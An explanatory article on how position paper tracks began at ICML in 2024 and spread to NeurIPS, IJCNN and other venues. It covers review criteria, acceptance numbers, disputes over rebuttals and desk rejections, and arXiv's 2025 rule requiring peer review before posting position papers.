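# How position paper tracks spread from ICML to NeurIPS and other conferences

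## The ICML track that others copied, 2024 and 2025

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are two of the leading annual machine learning conferences. ICML, which dates from 1980, is usually held in July, and NeurIPS is usually held in December. Most papers at both report something new, such as a method, a theorem or an experiment. In 2024 ICML opened a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what people in or around the field should do, such as which research to prioritise or how companies should treat outside testers. NeurIPS added its own track in 2025, and its organisers said ICML's had inspired it.

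A track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers, chairs, reviewers and criteria. The main track takes ordinary research papers.

### How a paper gets into the proceedings

In machine learning, unlike in many other sciences, a conference paper is usually the finished publication rather than a step toward a journal article. ICML's papers are archival, meaning they appear in the conference's formal proceedings, and ICML accepted only 27.5% of main-track submissions in 2024. Researchers seeking a job, a grant or tenure therefore have good reason to want a paper there. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) argue that such incentives also affect which positions people write up. A critique of an existing practice gives its author a discrete item for the publication record, they argue, while a proposal for a wholly new direction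 may look like speculation to a hiring committee. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

The process starts with a call for papers, a public document describing what a venue will accept and how it will judge submissions. Authors then upload an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, plus references and appendices. If the main text is longer, the organisers reject the paper before it reaches reviewers, which is known as desk rejection. ICML aims to obtain three reviews for each remaining paper. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities.

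In 2024 papers were due on 1 February. Reviewers bid for the submissions they wanted to read and had from mid-February to 14 March to write their reviews. Authors then had a week for the rebuttal, their reply to the reviews, and another week to discuss the paper with the reviewers. They could not upload a revised paper during this time, so they could only promise changes. The reviewers then conferred with the area chair, who oversees the reviewers of a group of papers and recommends a decision on each. ICML notified authors on 2 May. If a paper was accepted, its authors sent in a final version with their names on it, which ICML published through the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR).

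ICML publishes the reviews of all accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors agree. An acceptance rate calculated from the public reviews may therefore leave out some rejected papers.

### The call of December 2023

The four programme chairs explained the new track when they announced the 2024 call (Kolter, Heller and colleagues, *ICML 2024*). They wrote that the field had grown to the point where many of its most important discussions were happening outside technical papers. They wanted the conference to have a place for papers that advocate a viewpoint, and for the exchanges to be respectful.

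Kiri Wagstaff, the track's first chair, posted the call to a machine learning mailing list on 20 December 2023, six weeks before the deadline. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) said the goal was to publish papers that "stimulate (productive, civil) discussion on timely topics that need our community's input". Reviewers would judge a submission mainly on whether it presented a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure. The usual standards of scholarship still applied, including evidence, background and proper citation.

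On 10 January Wagstaff followed up with six review criteria:

- Position: the paper clearly states a position on a machine learning topic. Wagstaff's examples included a call to action, a value statement and a complaint about ICML's own procedures. Papers that describe new research without advocating anything belong in the main track.
- Support: the paper backs its position with clear reasoning, and with evidence where appropriate.
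- Significance: the paper demonstrates that the topic is important, for example because of its scope, timeliness or risks.
- Discussion potential: the topic is likely to inspire constructive discussion at ICML. The reviewer need not agree with the position.
- Communication quality: the paper is well organised and clear.
- Context: the paper discusses and cites the literature and events that bear on its position.

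The review form had a yes-or-no question for the first criterion and ratings from 1 to 4 for the other five. ICML also stated the rule about agreement more firmly on the form, telling reviewers, "Do not comment on whether you agree with the paper's position."

Reviewers finished by giving each paper an overall score from 1 to 10, but the criteria differed between the two tracks. A 10 in the main track required a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact, while a 10 for a position paper required an outstanding argument about an urgent issue that affects society beyond ICML. A position paper earned a 9 for a very compelling argument about an important issue that few people had discussed and that affected the whole ICML community, and a 7 for a solid argument about an issue that had already received attention but remained unresolved. A 1 was for papers that advocated nothing and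 had perhaps been submitted to the wrong track.

This scale leaves some room for a reviewer's own opinions, despite the instruction. The score depends heavily on how much the issue matters, and in many position papers the position is that the issue matters more than people think. A reviewer who disagrees can mark the paper down for significance without mentioning the disagreement.

The ICML organisers did not intend the track to be an easier way to get a paper accepted. In the main call for 2024, they anticipated "similar acceptance rates" for the two tracks.

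ICML also used a different format for position paper talks. Main-track speakers had 12 minutes to present and 3 for questions. Position paper speakers had 8 minutes to present their position, 2 minutes in which they had to present at least one viable opposing position, and 5 minutes of open microphone, during which anyone could comment without phrasing it as a question.

### What the 2025 call added

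Wagstaff (2024) announced the second round with a new co-chair, Jerry Zhu, on 7 December 2024 in *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*. Both are also among the editors of the 2025 conference proceedings, PMLR's *Volume 267*. The second call kept much of the first's wording but was considerably more prescriptive. The 2024 column below combines Wagstaff's posts with that year's review form and instructions to speakers.

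| Element | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Examples of positions, no general definition | An argument about "what should be done", usually with wider scope than a single research area |
| Main test | A "compelling perspective" | A "compelling position", whether or not the reviewer agrees |
| Controversy | No mention | "Controversial topics are welcome" |
| Examples of a position | Include complaints about ICML's procedures | Include policy proposals; complaints about ICML's procedures drop out |
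| Topics only in that year's list | Limits of large language models, foundation models, concerns of the AI ethics and safety communities, misinformation, research priorities | Regulation, ethics of research and deployment, guidance for users, what new researchers need to know |
| Title | No rule | Must start with "Position:" and state the position |
| Abstract and introduction | No rule | Abstract must identify the paper as a position paper and state the position; introduction must state it in bold |
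| Opposing views | Two minutes of each talk | A compulsory section of the paper |
| Review criteria | Six | Seven |

Some of the smaller edits suggest a shift towards policy. The first criterion's list of possible topics for a position began with "research" in 2024 and with "policy" in 2025. ICML also narrowed what counted as arguing about research. Authors could argue for or against a research direction, but no longer for or against a particular algorithm or solution.

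The seventh criterion related to the alternative views section, in which authors set out and answer credible positions opposed to their own. ICML specified that these positions be "viable (not strawmen)". On 28 January 2025, two days before full papers were due, the organisers amended the call to clarify that the section had to be in the main body, not an appendix. This leaves authors less space for their own argument, because the eight-page limit is the same as in the main track. The idea seems to come from the 2024 talks, which included two minutes for opposing positions. That applied only to accepted papers that earned a talk, whereas from 2025 every submission needed the section, and reviewers assessed it.

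The title rule is harder to date. Neither Wagstaff's posts nor the 2024 review form mentions one, but every paper in the 2024 conference session *Oral 1B Positions on How We Do Machine Learning Research* has a title that begins with "Position:", so the prefix was in use by the time the first papers came out. The 2025 call made the prefix a condition of submission and added a harder requirement, that the title state the position. ICML illustrated this with a made-up research area. "Position: Quantum Atelic Learning Methods Should Employ Psychic Insights" was acceptable, as was a title calling for an end to research on the psychic properties of machine learning. "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" was not acceptable, even with "A Perspective on" added before the subject.

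The passing titles are instructions to do something or to stop doing it, so a reader can object before opening the paper, while the failing titles only name a subject. One of the 2024 prizewinners, "Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining", would have needed a new title to meet this standard in 2025.

ICML seems to have enforced its title rule loosely. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a bibliographic listing of the accepted position papers, includes "The Right to AI" and "Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment", neither of which states a position in its title. ICML still kept both the title rule and the alternative views section for 2026.

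Position papers otherwise mostly followed the main track's rules. In 2025, however, their authors did not have to review other submissions in return, and a broader impact statement was optional.

### How many papers got in

ICML's fact sheet for 2024 lists 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers. For 2025, ICML reported 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers, with a main-track acceptance rate of 27%. The main track grew by roughly a quarter, while the position track stayed about the same size and made up 2% to 3% of the conference's papers in both years. Of the 73 position papers in 2025, dblp lists 12 as talks, 12 as spotlight posters and 49 as ordinary posters.

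Neither fact sheet gives the number of position papers submitted. Only the accepted papers can be counted, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated for either year, and the forecast of similar rates remains unchecked.

Yang and colleagues collected every 2025 ICML position paper with a readable file and at least one complete review from OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviewing. Of these 96 papers, ICML had accepted 73 and rejected 23. Dividing 73 by 96 would overstate the track's acceptance rate, possibly by a lot, because desk-rejected papers and rejected papers that their authors withdrew are not public. Yang and colleagues also warn against reading the split as an acceptance rate.

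### What the papers asked for, and of whom

Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the same 96 papers by their main claim. It labelled 79.2% as "reformist", meaning that they propose to adjust or improve something the field already does, and 11.5% as "normative", meaning that they propose a direction the field is not yet pursuing. A human annotator who had not seen the model's labels agreed with 81% of them across the ICML and NeurIPS papers in the study. The categories overlap, since a paper that criticizes one benchmark and recommends another partly fits both, and including the missing rejected papers could shift the shares. Still, the reformist majority is large enough that it probably holds for the public papers.

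The papers' intended audiences varied more than those percentages suggest. In the 2024 session on how to do research, Florian Karl and colleagues addressed their own field. They argued that researchers put too much weight on whether a new method predicts better than the last one, and called on the community to make publishing negative results normal. In the same session, Shayne Longpre and colleagues addressed the major developers of generative AI. Outside researchers who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts or facing legal action under the companies' terms of service, so the paper asked the developers to commit to a "safe harbor", a legal and technical guarantee that public interest safety research would bring neither penalty.

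Two papers shared the outstanding position paper award in 2025, and AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) reprints both abstracts. "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work", by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty, has the longer list of demands. It argues that people who work on AI safety should look beyond harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, and address AI's effect on jobs. It also recommends support for workers through the transition, an international copyright regime with collective licensing so that creators are paid for training data, and a "pro-worker" framework for governing AI globally. Most of this would take legislation and agreements between countries, which are beyond the power of anyone at ICML in a professional capacity.

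Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee, the other winners, proposed changes that the organisers in the room could make. Leading AI conferences were each receiving more than 10,000 submissions, and complaints about careless reviews were growing. The three asked conferences to let authors evaluate the reviews they receive, in a two-stage procedure meant to limit retaliation, and to give reviewers formal credit for good work. They presented the paper in a session that Wagstaff moderated.

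In another paper presented in that session, ICML's *Oral 1B Positions*, Bruno Mlodozeniec, David Krueger and Richard Turner argued that ordinary probabilistic modelling can answer any question about cause and effect, so researchers do not need the special frameworks and notation that many consider essential. They were addressing a dispute among specialists about method and made no demands of institutions, but their paper went through the same track, under the same criteria, as the proposal for worldwide rules on AI and labour.

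## The first NeurIPS track, 2025

Barbara Engelhardt and Cynthia Rudin, the first chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track, announced it in April 2025, while ICML was partway through its second round. *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025) said that people now encountered AI in many settings, some of them high-stakes, and that the researchers who designed the methods should discuss the effects. Katherine Gorman later took over from Rudin, and she and Engelhardt said they were building on Wagstaff's work at ICML but wanted the two tracks to be "distinct and unique".

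### What NeurIPS copied and what it changed

Much of the NeurIPS call repeats ICML's 2025 call word for word. NeurIPS used the same definition of a position paper, the same main test and the same seven criteria in the same order. It also kept the made-up titles about psychic machine learning and referred authors to ICML's 2024 position papers for examples.

Most of the changes were small. NeurIPS added a question about how the field's work could serve "positive or destructive ends" in areas such as government, the military and medicine. It also added a topic on the role of symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules) now that deep learning dominates. Authors had nine pages instead of eight. The title still had to state the position but, according to the NeurIPS (2025) FAQ, did not need to label the paper as a position paper.

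The change to the alternative views section mattered more. ICML required one in every submission, while NeurIPS said that a paper "can (if appropriate)" include one and told reviewers to consider opposing positions "if relevant". Authors could therefore leave out an obvious opposing view, although a reviewer could still mark the paper down for the omission.

### Desk rejections and semi-technical papers

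NeurIPS had received 657 position papers when submissions closed on 22 May, a week after the main track's deadline. The organisers desk-rejected 140 of them, or 21%. They rejected papers if the argument was hard to understand, the formatting was wrong or the title did not match the argument. They did all of this screening without AI, and sometimes three organisers read the same paper. They then reviewed every rejected paper again.

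Many of the submissions were what the chairs called "semi-technical" papers, which present a method, offer benchmark results as evidence and argue that the community should adopt the method for a wide range of problems. The chairs desk-rejected these papers because their scope was narrow and technical reviewers were better placed to assess them. They suggested submitting to the technical track or to a workshop on the method instead.

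This rule seems reasonable, because without it researchers could take a paper that the main track had rejected, add a sentence urging everyone to use the method, and resubmit it to reviewers whose main job was to judge the argument. But authors could easily have missed the rule. The call excluded papers that describe new research "without advocating a position", and a semi-technical paper does advocate one. The clearest warning was in parentheses in the first criterion, where NeurIPS had copied ICML's exclusion of arguments about "a particular algorithm or solution".

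The chairs also apologised for how they had announced the rejections. Most rejected authors had probably received only a few short notes, so the chairs emailed them one by one to explain. They let a few papers through to review after internal debate they described as "pretty intense". They considered a public appeals process because the criteria were more subjective than authors were used to.

### Reviews without a rebuttal

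Unlike ICML in 2024, NeurIPS did not allow rebuttals for position papers. The chairs first explained why in August, in NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025). They wrote that rebuttals usually clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which reviewers of position papers were not evaluating. They also wanted arguments about a paper's substance to happen in public, on OpenReview or wherever the authors preferred, rather than privately with reviewers.

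The chairs gave another reason when they announced their decisions. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) cites research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to "peer review bullying". The chairs had also hoped for more civil exchanges and were working to a tight timetable.

Authors filled in a private survey instead of writing a rebuttal. They could report concerns about a review's integrity and explain how they would change the paper in response to the feedback. Authors who suspected misconduct could also ask for adjudication, in which the organisers looked into a reviewer's behaviour. This was meant to address procedural problems, not to alter scores afterwards, but area chairs and programme chairs could see the requests when making decisions. Several investigations were still open when the decisions came out.

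Authors objected that they could not discuss possible changes with the reviewers, as NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged in *What’s new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*. They could tell the chairs what they planned to revise, but they could not find out whether the revision would satisfy the reviewer who had asked for it.

The chairs' point about experiments is the weakest part of their case, because a reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment, and the argument is most of what reviewers judge in a position paper. Public debate was also a poor alternative for authors whose papers never became public. Yang and colleagues found only 55 rejected NeurIPS papers with public reviews, although the track had rejected 456 after the screening stage.

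The worry about pressure on reviewers has better support, some of it from the main track, which kept its rebuttals. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes main-track reviewers who raised their scores just to end a back-and-forth with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. That is a reason to distrust some score increases after rebuttals, but not to deny authors any reply, and NeurIPS restored author-reviewer discussion for 2026. The organisers called adjudication "noisy" but credited it with exposing some cases of misconduct.

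### Missing reviewers and late decisions

The track needed at least three reviews for each paper, or nearly 1,500 for the 496 papers that remained after desk rejections and withdrawals. NeurIPS later estimated that about 35% of the reviewers were unresponsive. The chairs had to recruit many emergency reviewers and give them time to read.

The chairs blamed the new format, uncertainty about what reviewers were supposed to do, and more dropouts than they had planned for. Position track reviewers may also have had less incentive to review carefully, because the main track introduced penalties for careless reviewing in 2025 and the position track didn't join the scheme until 2026. The penalties allowed organisers to withhold reviews from authors who had not finished their own reviewing on time. The main track also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

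In August the chairs still planned to notify authors on 18 September. The timetable in the call, which seems to have been revised after the survey replaced the rebuttal, gives 25 September. When the chairs realised they would be late, they emailed authors to suggest preparing their papers for other conferences before the decisions arrived. This was of limited help, because conferences generally don't accept papers that are still under review elsewhere. Some authors missed the deadlines for resubmitting their rejected papers, and the organisers apologised.

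### Forty papers

NeurIPS accepted 40 position papers, about 8% of the 496 viable papers and about 6% of the original 657. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS. That rate is three to four times the position track's.

The position track chairs said they had chosen to accept few papers. They wanted to give each one more attention, with new presentation formats and advice on communicating its message, so that it could become a "springboard for public discussion". They acknowledged that this meant rejecting some papers with high scores. A shortage of space probably does not explain the gap, since the main-track chairs said they had finished comfortably below the venue's capacity.

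Critics replied that the track was exclusive and that accepting so few papers limited the range of viewpoints. The chairs answered that the 40 papers covered many of the topics they had seen people raise. But the papers could cover a topic without covering the disagreement about it. For example, a single paper in favour of regulation would put that topic on the programme without including a paper against it, and it might not describe opposing views either, because the alternative views section was optional. The chairs stood by their decision for 2025 but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept a larger share of submissions.

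It is hard to tell how much amplification the authors received in return. Nine of the 40 papers were presented on stage on 4 December. Three had 20 minutes each in NeurIPS's *Oral 3C Position Paper Orals*. The other six were split between two half-hour panels in NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels*, or ten minutes per paper. In *NeurIPS 2025*, one attendee, Brunelle (2025), wrote up all three talks at length and especially liked that they took a stronger moral stance than most sessions. The chairs wanted this kind of response, but it is only one blog post.

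### What the accepted papers argued

The table groups 17 of the 40 accepted papers by subject, including all nine that were presented on stage. Seven of the other eight come from the reference list in Yang and colleagues, which appears to put each conference's accepted papers before its rejected ones. Because more than half of the 17 are stage papers, the table probably overstates the share of papers about policy.

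| Subject | Papers | What their authors argue |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and policy | 5 | The EU's AI Act helps innovation; governments should regulate AI that personalises content in real time; NeurIPS should build consensus on AI policy; two papers compare machine unlearning with what the law expects of it |
| Power and democracy | 2 | Collective bargaining can counter the concentration of power through AI; people should not abandon the democratisation of AI for the wrong reasons |
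| Consent and privacy in research | 2 | Researchers should stop using nude images without consent; they should do more to protect pedestrians who appear in their datasets |
| Research publishing | 2 | Conferences should open a track for refutations and critiques; researchers should stop flooding the field with AI-generated survey papers |
| Measuring and testing AI | 2 | Tests should account for AI systems that behave strategically; the field should measure capability per resource as well as scale |
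| Technical research directions | 4 | Researchers should map the world's models; simulations of society need to simulate thought; large language models fall short as multi-agent systems; biology is the next challenge for physics-informed machine learning |

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after someone withdraws consent. It appeals to regulators, but both papers on the subject warn that the technical methods don't match what lawmakers hope to get from them.

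Raad Khraishi and colleagues made the most detailed case for new regulation among the three talks. Social media platforms already choose which uploaded videos to show each person. They expect that AI will soon generate a video for one viewer, observe the reaction and adjust the next video within seconds. They compare the result to "digital heroin" and argue that adolescents would be especially vulnerable. Brunelle reports that the speaker proposed a legal category called a "Designated Addictive System" for services that mainly aim to maximise engagement. Companies would have to show before launch how they planned to reduce the harm, and then undergo regular public audits. Possible measures included enforced breaks, limits for children and penalties linked to revenue.

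The paper's evidence comes from clinical observations of social media addiction and neuroscience research on feedback and dopamine. The argument therefore depends on whether generating content makes the existing problem much worse or only gives platforms more videos. If it only gives them more videos, the case for regulating engagement may still be strong, but it would also apply to ordinary recommendation systems.

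Josu Eguíluz and colleagues defended an existing law, the EU's AI Act. They were responding to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are clear. They argued that the Act deals with both halves of the problem by setting rules according to risk while letting companies test products under a regulator's supervision. They also drew analogies with aviation and pharmaceuticals to argue that a lack of well-designed regulation had already done immense damage. Brunelle was "torn" about this, and worried that the EU was as prone to capture by special interests as the United States.

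*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), another governance paper, was addressed to the conference itself. Several institutions already produce evidence for policymakers and a few have begun to synthesise it, but Bommasani found "a complete void" in consensus formation. The paper recommends that NeurIPS run pilots based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. This would go well beyond hosting a debate, since NeurIPS would have to decide what counts as the field's view. Accepting the paper did not commit the organisers to the proposal, because reviewers could recommend a paper without agreeing with its position.

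Yang and colleagues classified 70.5% of the 95 public NeurIPS papers, including rejected ones, as reformist, which was also the majority category at ICML. Another 23.2% were normative, about twice ICML's share, but the difference may not be real because so many rejected papers are missing from the sample.

### The complaint about technical topics

Many people in the community thought the track was biased against technical subjects. In 2026, NeurIPS explained that some of the technical submissions had been semi-technical papers that belonged in the main track, and that the reviewers may have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise.

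The chairs had already given a more direct explanation in 2025. They wrote that the papers they did not accept included some "excellent papers with high technical merit" that needed specialised knowledge, which might limit broader discussion, or that focused more on methods than the chairs had envisioned. This preference about subject matter applied to papers that had survived the desk rejections. The 2026 reply does not mention it.

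Despite this preference, NeurIPS accepted Julien Martinelli's paper on biology and physics-informed machine learning, and David McCoy and colleagues' paper on capability per resource, which comes fairly close to being semi-technical because it includes a framework for allocating resources in language models. But none of the nine papers presented on stage was mainly about how models learn or how well they perform. ICML accepted papers on narrower subjects that year, including one arguing that constants matter in regret bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much a learning algorithm loses compared with the best possible choices.

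It is less clear whether the reviewers shared the chairs' preference. Yang and colleagues had a model score each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely its argument was tied to something concrete, such as a benchmark, a dataset or an experiment. Among the NeurIPS papers, these scores had almost no correlation with the reviewers' ratings (−0.028), so reviewers do not seem to have penalised papers for being empirical. This is weak evidence about technical topics, because a paper can be full of measurements and still be about policy, and a second model agreed with only half of the scores. A better test would compare the ratings of technical and non-technical papers across all 496 viable submissions, but most of these are not public.

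## Other conferences, workshops and the arXiv rule, 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS credited ICML for the idea of a position paper track, but few other venues have. Some opened similar tracks without mentioning ICML, and others had been inviting opinion papers for years before 2024. Counting every conference that now takes position papers would therefore exaggerate ICML's influence.

### Where ICML's influence is clear

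The track most similar to ICML's is at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). In IJCNN's *Call for Position Papers*, the organisers announced a new track for 2025, with papers due on 15 February. They did not mention ICML, but their six review criteria had the same names, in the same order, as ICML's in 2024: position, support, significance, discussion potential, communication quality and context. Some definitions are also nearly identical. Wagstaff had asked for papers that were "well organized and clearly written", and IJCNN added only the word "coherent".

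The IJCNN organisers very likely took their criteria from ICML. They probably used the 2024 list, because theirs lacks the seventh criterion, on alternative views, which ICML had added two months before IJCNN's deadline.

IJCNN left out some of ICML's safeguards. Its criteria do not include a reminder that reviewers need not agree with a paper, and it did not require authors to answer opposing views. Titles had to begin with "Position Paper:" but did not have to state the position. IJCNN planned to move papers submitted to the wrong track to a research track, whereas NeurIPS desk-rejected semi-technical papers.

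IJCNN's publication terms were as good as ICML's. It gave each accepted paper a talk or a poster and published it in the proceedings on IEEE Xplore, the digital library of a large engineering society. The organisers promised decisions by 31 March, about six weeks after the deadline, whereas ICML took three months in 2024.

IJCNN may not have kept the track for 2027. Its flyer lists calls for regular papers, tutorials, workshops, competitions and panels, but not for position papers. The organisers plan to post more information later, so they could still add the track.

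CISPA's *Position Paper*, a course assignment hosted by a German research centre for information security, also follows ICML's format. Students have to state their position in bold in the introduction, include an alternative views section and use ICML's template. The instructors refer them to ICML's calls for more information.

### Similar tracks that do not mention ICML

ANNPR's *Call For Papers* announced a position track for the 2026 edition of this small workshop on neural networks in pattern recognition, with a deadline of 4 July. Papers were to take a "clear standpoint", which could be supported by arguments, existing literature or preliminary observations. The track resembles ICML's in name and purpose but not in wording or rules. The organisers said that AI was advancing at an unprecedented pace and raising questions about evaluation, reproducibility and social impact, concerns that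 could have led them to the same idea independently.

SafeComp, a conference on safety-critical computer systems, invited position papers by 10 July 2026, but it uses the term more broadly than ICML does. Its *Position track papers* include brief new ideas and unfinished work as well as opinion pieces. ICML would send a report on unfinished research to its main track or, more likely, reject it.

### Formats that are older than ICML's

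In RecSys' *Call for Contributions* for 2026, the organisers of the leading conference on recommender systems invited "Past, Present, and Future" papers, which could be position papers, histories of the field or agendas for future research. They reused most of the wording from a track of the same name that RecSys opened in 2016 to mark its tenth year. The 2016 programme had 9 such papers alongside 51 technical papers. In one of them, listed in RecSys' *Paper Session 7*, Tamas Motajcsek and colleagues put algorithms aside to reflect on recommendation, and called the result a position paper.

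The 2026 version is more demanding than the 2016 one. In 2016 reviewers judged these papers on originality and creativity, and accepted papers received "brief entertaining oral presentations", some at birthday events. In 2026 the papers are part of the main track, with at least three reviewers each and the same deadlines and criteria as research papers: relevance, originality, rigour and impact. This gives position papers the prestige of the main track, but leaves reviewers without a separate standard for judging an argument.

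RecSys allows a rebuttal of only 500 characters, in which authors may point out factual errors or misconceptions. If they propose revisions, the organisers leave the rebuttal out of the discussion. This is a compromise between ICML's week of discussion and the 2025 NeurIPS track, which had no rebuttal. A commentary on a recommender systems news site, *Call for Papers for ACM RecSys 2026*, praised the limit for encouraging "review correction" rather than "review negotiation". The limit suits factual errors better than misread arguments, which can take more than about 80 words to explain.

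SaTML, a machine learning conference, invited position papers before ICML did. Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, announced the new conference in May 2022, 19 months before ICML's first call for position papers. IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists position papers as one of three categories, with research papers and papers that systematise existing knowledge. Computer systems research used the term earlier. SIGOPS's *Paper Submission Instructions* for a 2017 workshop on operating systems limited position papers to five pages.

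Other conferences use the name "Blue Sky" for papers about long-term research ideas. The International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) has had such a track since at least 2019, when it excluded preliminary work and asked for novelty, rigour and critical reflection. In the 2026 call, *Blue Sky Ideas*, the chairs freed authors from the main track's "result-oriented standards". Reviewers assess how visionary an idea is, how well the authors understand earlier research and who might benefit. A paper that urged researchers to stop doing something could do well at ICML but would probably struggle in this track unless it also proposed something new.

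For 2027, AAMAS's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* added a requirement that authors describe their past work and expertise in a form field that only the track chairs can see. The chairs then "lightly evaluate" whether the authors are qualified to advocate the idea. Reviewers still do not know who wrote the paper, but the chairs' check could put newcomers at a disadvantage even when their argument is good.

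The Computing Community Consortium, which works with funding organisations to turn research visions into funded programmes, sponsors several Blue Sky tracks. *Announcing Call for Blue Sky Papers Track at HyperText 2022* (Hunter, 2022) advertised one almost two years before ICML's track. *Call for Papers* (Gill, 2025) announced another for the Health Day on 5 August 2025 at KDD, a data mining conference, and welcomed speculative proposals about research priorities and the effects of digital health on society. *Call for Papers* (Mackoul, 2026) announced one for ICDM, another data mining conference, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. Blue Sky papers are also a form of advocacy, but a natural audience for them is the people who decide what research to fund.

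The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is comparable to ICML and NeurIPS, offers no position paper track in its *Call for Papers* for 2026 or in the one for 2027, posted on 28 July 2026. Authors could submit an argument under "societal considerations", one of the listed topics, but the calls include no separate criteria for such papers. ICLR does have a track for blog posts, which ran for the fourth time in 2025.

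The table compares the formats whose terms are clearest.

| Venue and format | Maximum length | Do reviewers see the authors' names? | Link to ICML's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025, position papers | 8 pages plus references | No | |
| IJCNN 2025, position papers | Same as its main track | No | Very likely, from the criteria |
| ANNPR 2026, position papers | 12 pages including references | Yes | Possible |
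| RecSys 2026, Past, Present, and Future | 4 pages plus references | No | Unlikely; the format dates from 2016 |
| AAMAS 2026, Blue Sky | 4 pages plus references | No | Unlikely; the track existed by 2019 |
| ICDM 2026, Blue Sky | 4 pages plus references | Yes | Unlikely; the sponsor backed such tracks by 2022 |

### Position papers at workshops

Workshops are smaller meetings on a single subject, often held alongside a conference, and many take position papers without giving them a separate track. In a call for the workshop *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, Wang (2026) welcomed position and policy papers as well as technical ones on how AI should change authorship, peer review and the running of conferences. Authors could submit up to four or nine pages by 29 August, and the organisers planned to announce decisions a month later. The organisers also used the call to recruit reviewers,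 who could nominate themselves.

The 2025 workshop on Practical Adoption Challenges of ML for Systems (PACMI) was about using machine learning in computer systems. The organisers invited position papers on new challenges and possible designs, and scheduled decisions for 24 days after the submission deadline.

Such short timetables leave little time for careful reviewing, and neither includes a rebuttal. Authors may get useful comments and an audience of specialists, but acceptance is weaker evidence of a good argument than it would be at ICML. Papers at the NeurIPS workshop are also non-archival, so authors don't get a publication in formal proceedings to show a hiring committee, but they can usually develop the paper and publish it elsewhere. PACMI offers optional publication in ACM proceedings and does not rule out a later paper at a major conference.

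### arXiv's rule on position papers

Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review is over. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would take position papers and review articles, which survey existing research, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof. The Decoder reported that ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology.

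arXiv blamed the volume of submissions. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, it said that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and described many of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. Both the figure and the complaint about bibliographies concern review articles, so they are weaker grounds for restricting position papers.

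arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, but its moderators had let some in at their discretion.

The rule could hurt early-career authors. A famous researcher can expect people to read an argument on a blog, while a doctoral student has more need of arXiv's audience and a dated paper that others can cite. The student may also have to apply for jobs before a conference makes its decision. But the old practice was also biased, since arXiv's exceptions for review articles were for work of academic interest by known researchers, according to 404 Media. A double-blind conference track should reduce that advantage.

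As an alternative to arXiv, Stanford Libraries invited Stanford researchers to post these papers in the university's repository, where each paper immediately gets a permanent identifier for citations. The repository doesn't replace arXiv's readership or help students elsewhere.

Acceptance at a workshop probably does not satisfy the rule, because arXiv asks for both successful peer review and acceptance by a journal or conference. Papers from workshops with formal proceedings might be more likely to qualify than papers from non-archival ones.

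The rule should make a place in a reviewed track more valuable. Previously, authors could try to post a position paper on arXiv at once, and conference acceptance was an extra credential. Now they must wait for a conference to accept the paper, which would take three months on ICML's 2024 timetable, and if it is rejected they have to start again elsewhere. Researchers can post an ordinary research paper on the day they submit it. The rule therefore gives people a reason to submit to position tracks, but also a reason to add an experiment to an argument and call it research, which could produce more of the semi-technical papers that NeurIPS didn't want.

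The rule could plausibly have increased submissions, but that is much harder to show. The first NeurIPS track closed to submissions five months before arXiv's announcement, so the rule cannot explain its size. The track grew in 2026, but by then more researchers had heard of it and AI had made papers easier to write. Stronger evidence would be position tracks growing much faster than main tracks after October 2025, with most of the increase coming from authors who would otherwise have used arXiv.

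### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) posted *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* to arXiv in June, before the rule took effect, and NeurIPS later accepted it. Under the new rule, they would have had to wait for that acceptance before posting it.

They complain that conferences have no good way to correct published papers. Conferences lack editorial boards that can remove a flawed paper, and usually have no way to attach a correction. Critics therefore turn to social media, where nobody checks their claims and the author with more followers may win the argument. They can also publish in a less prominent venue, but few people may notice. One critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

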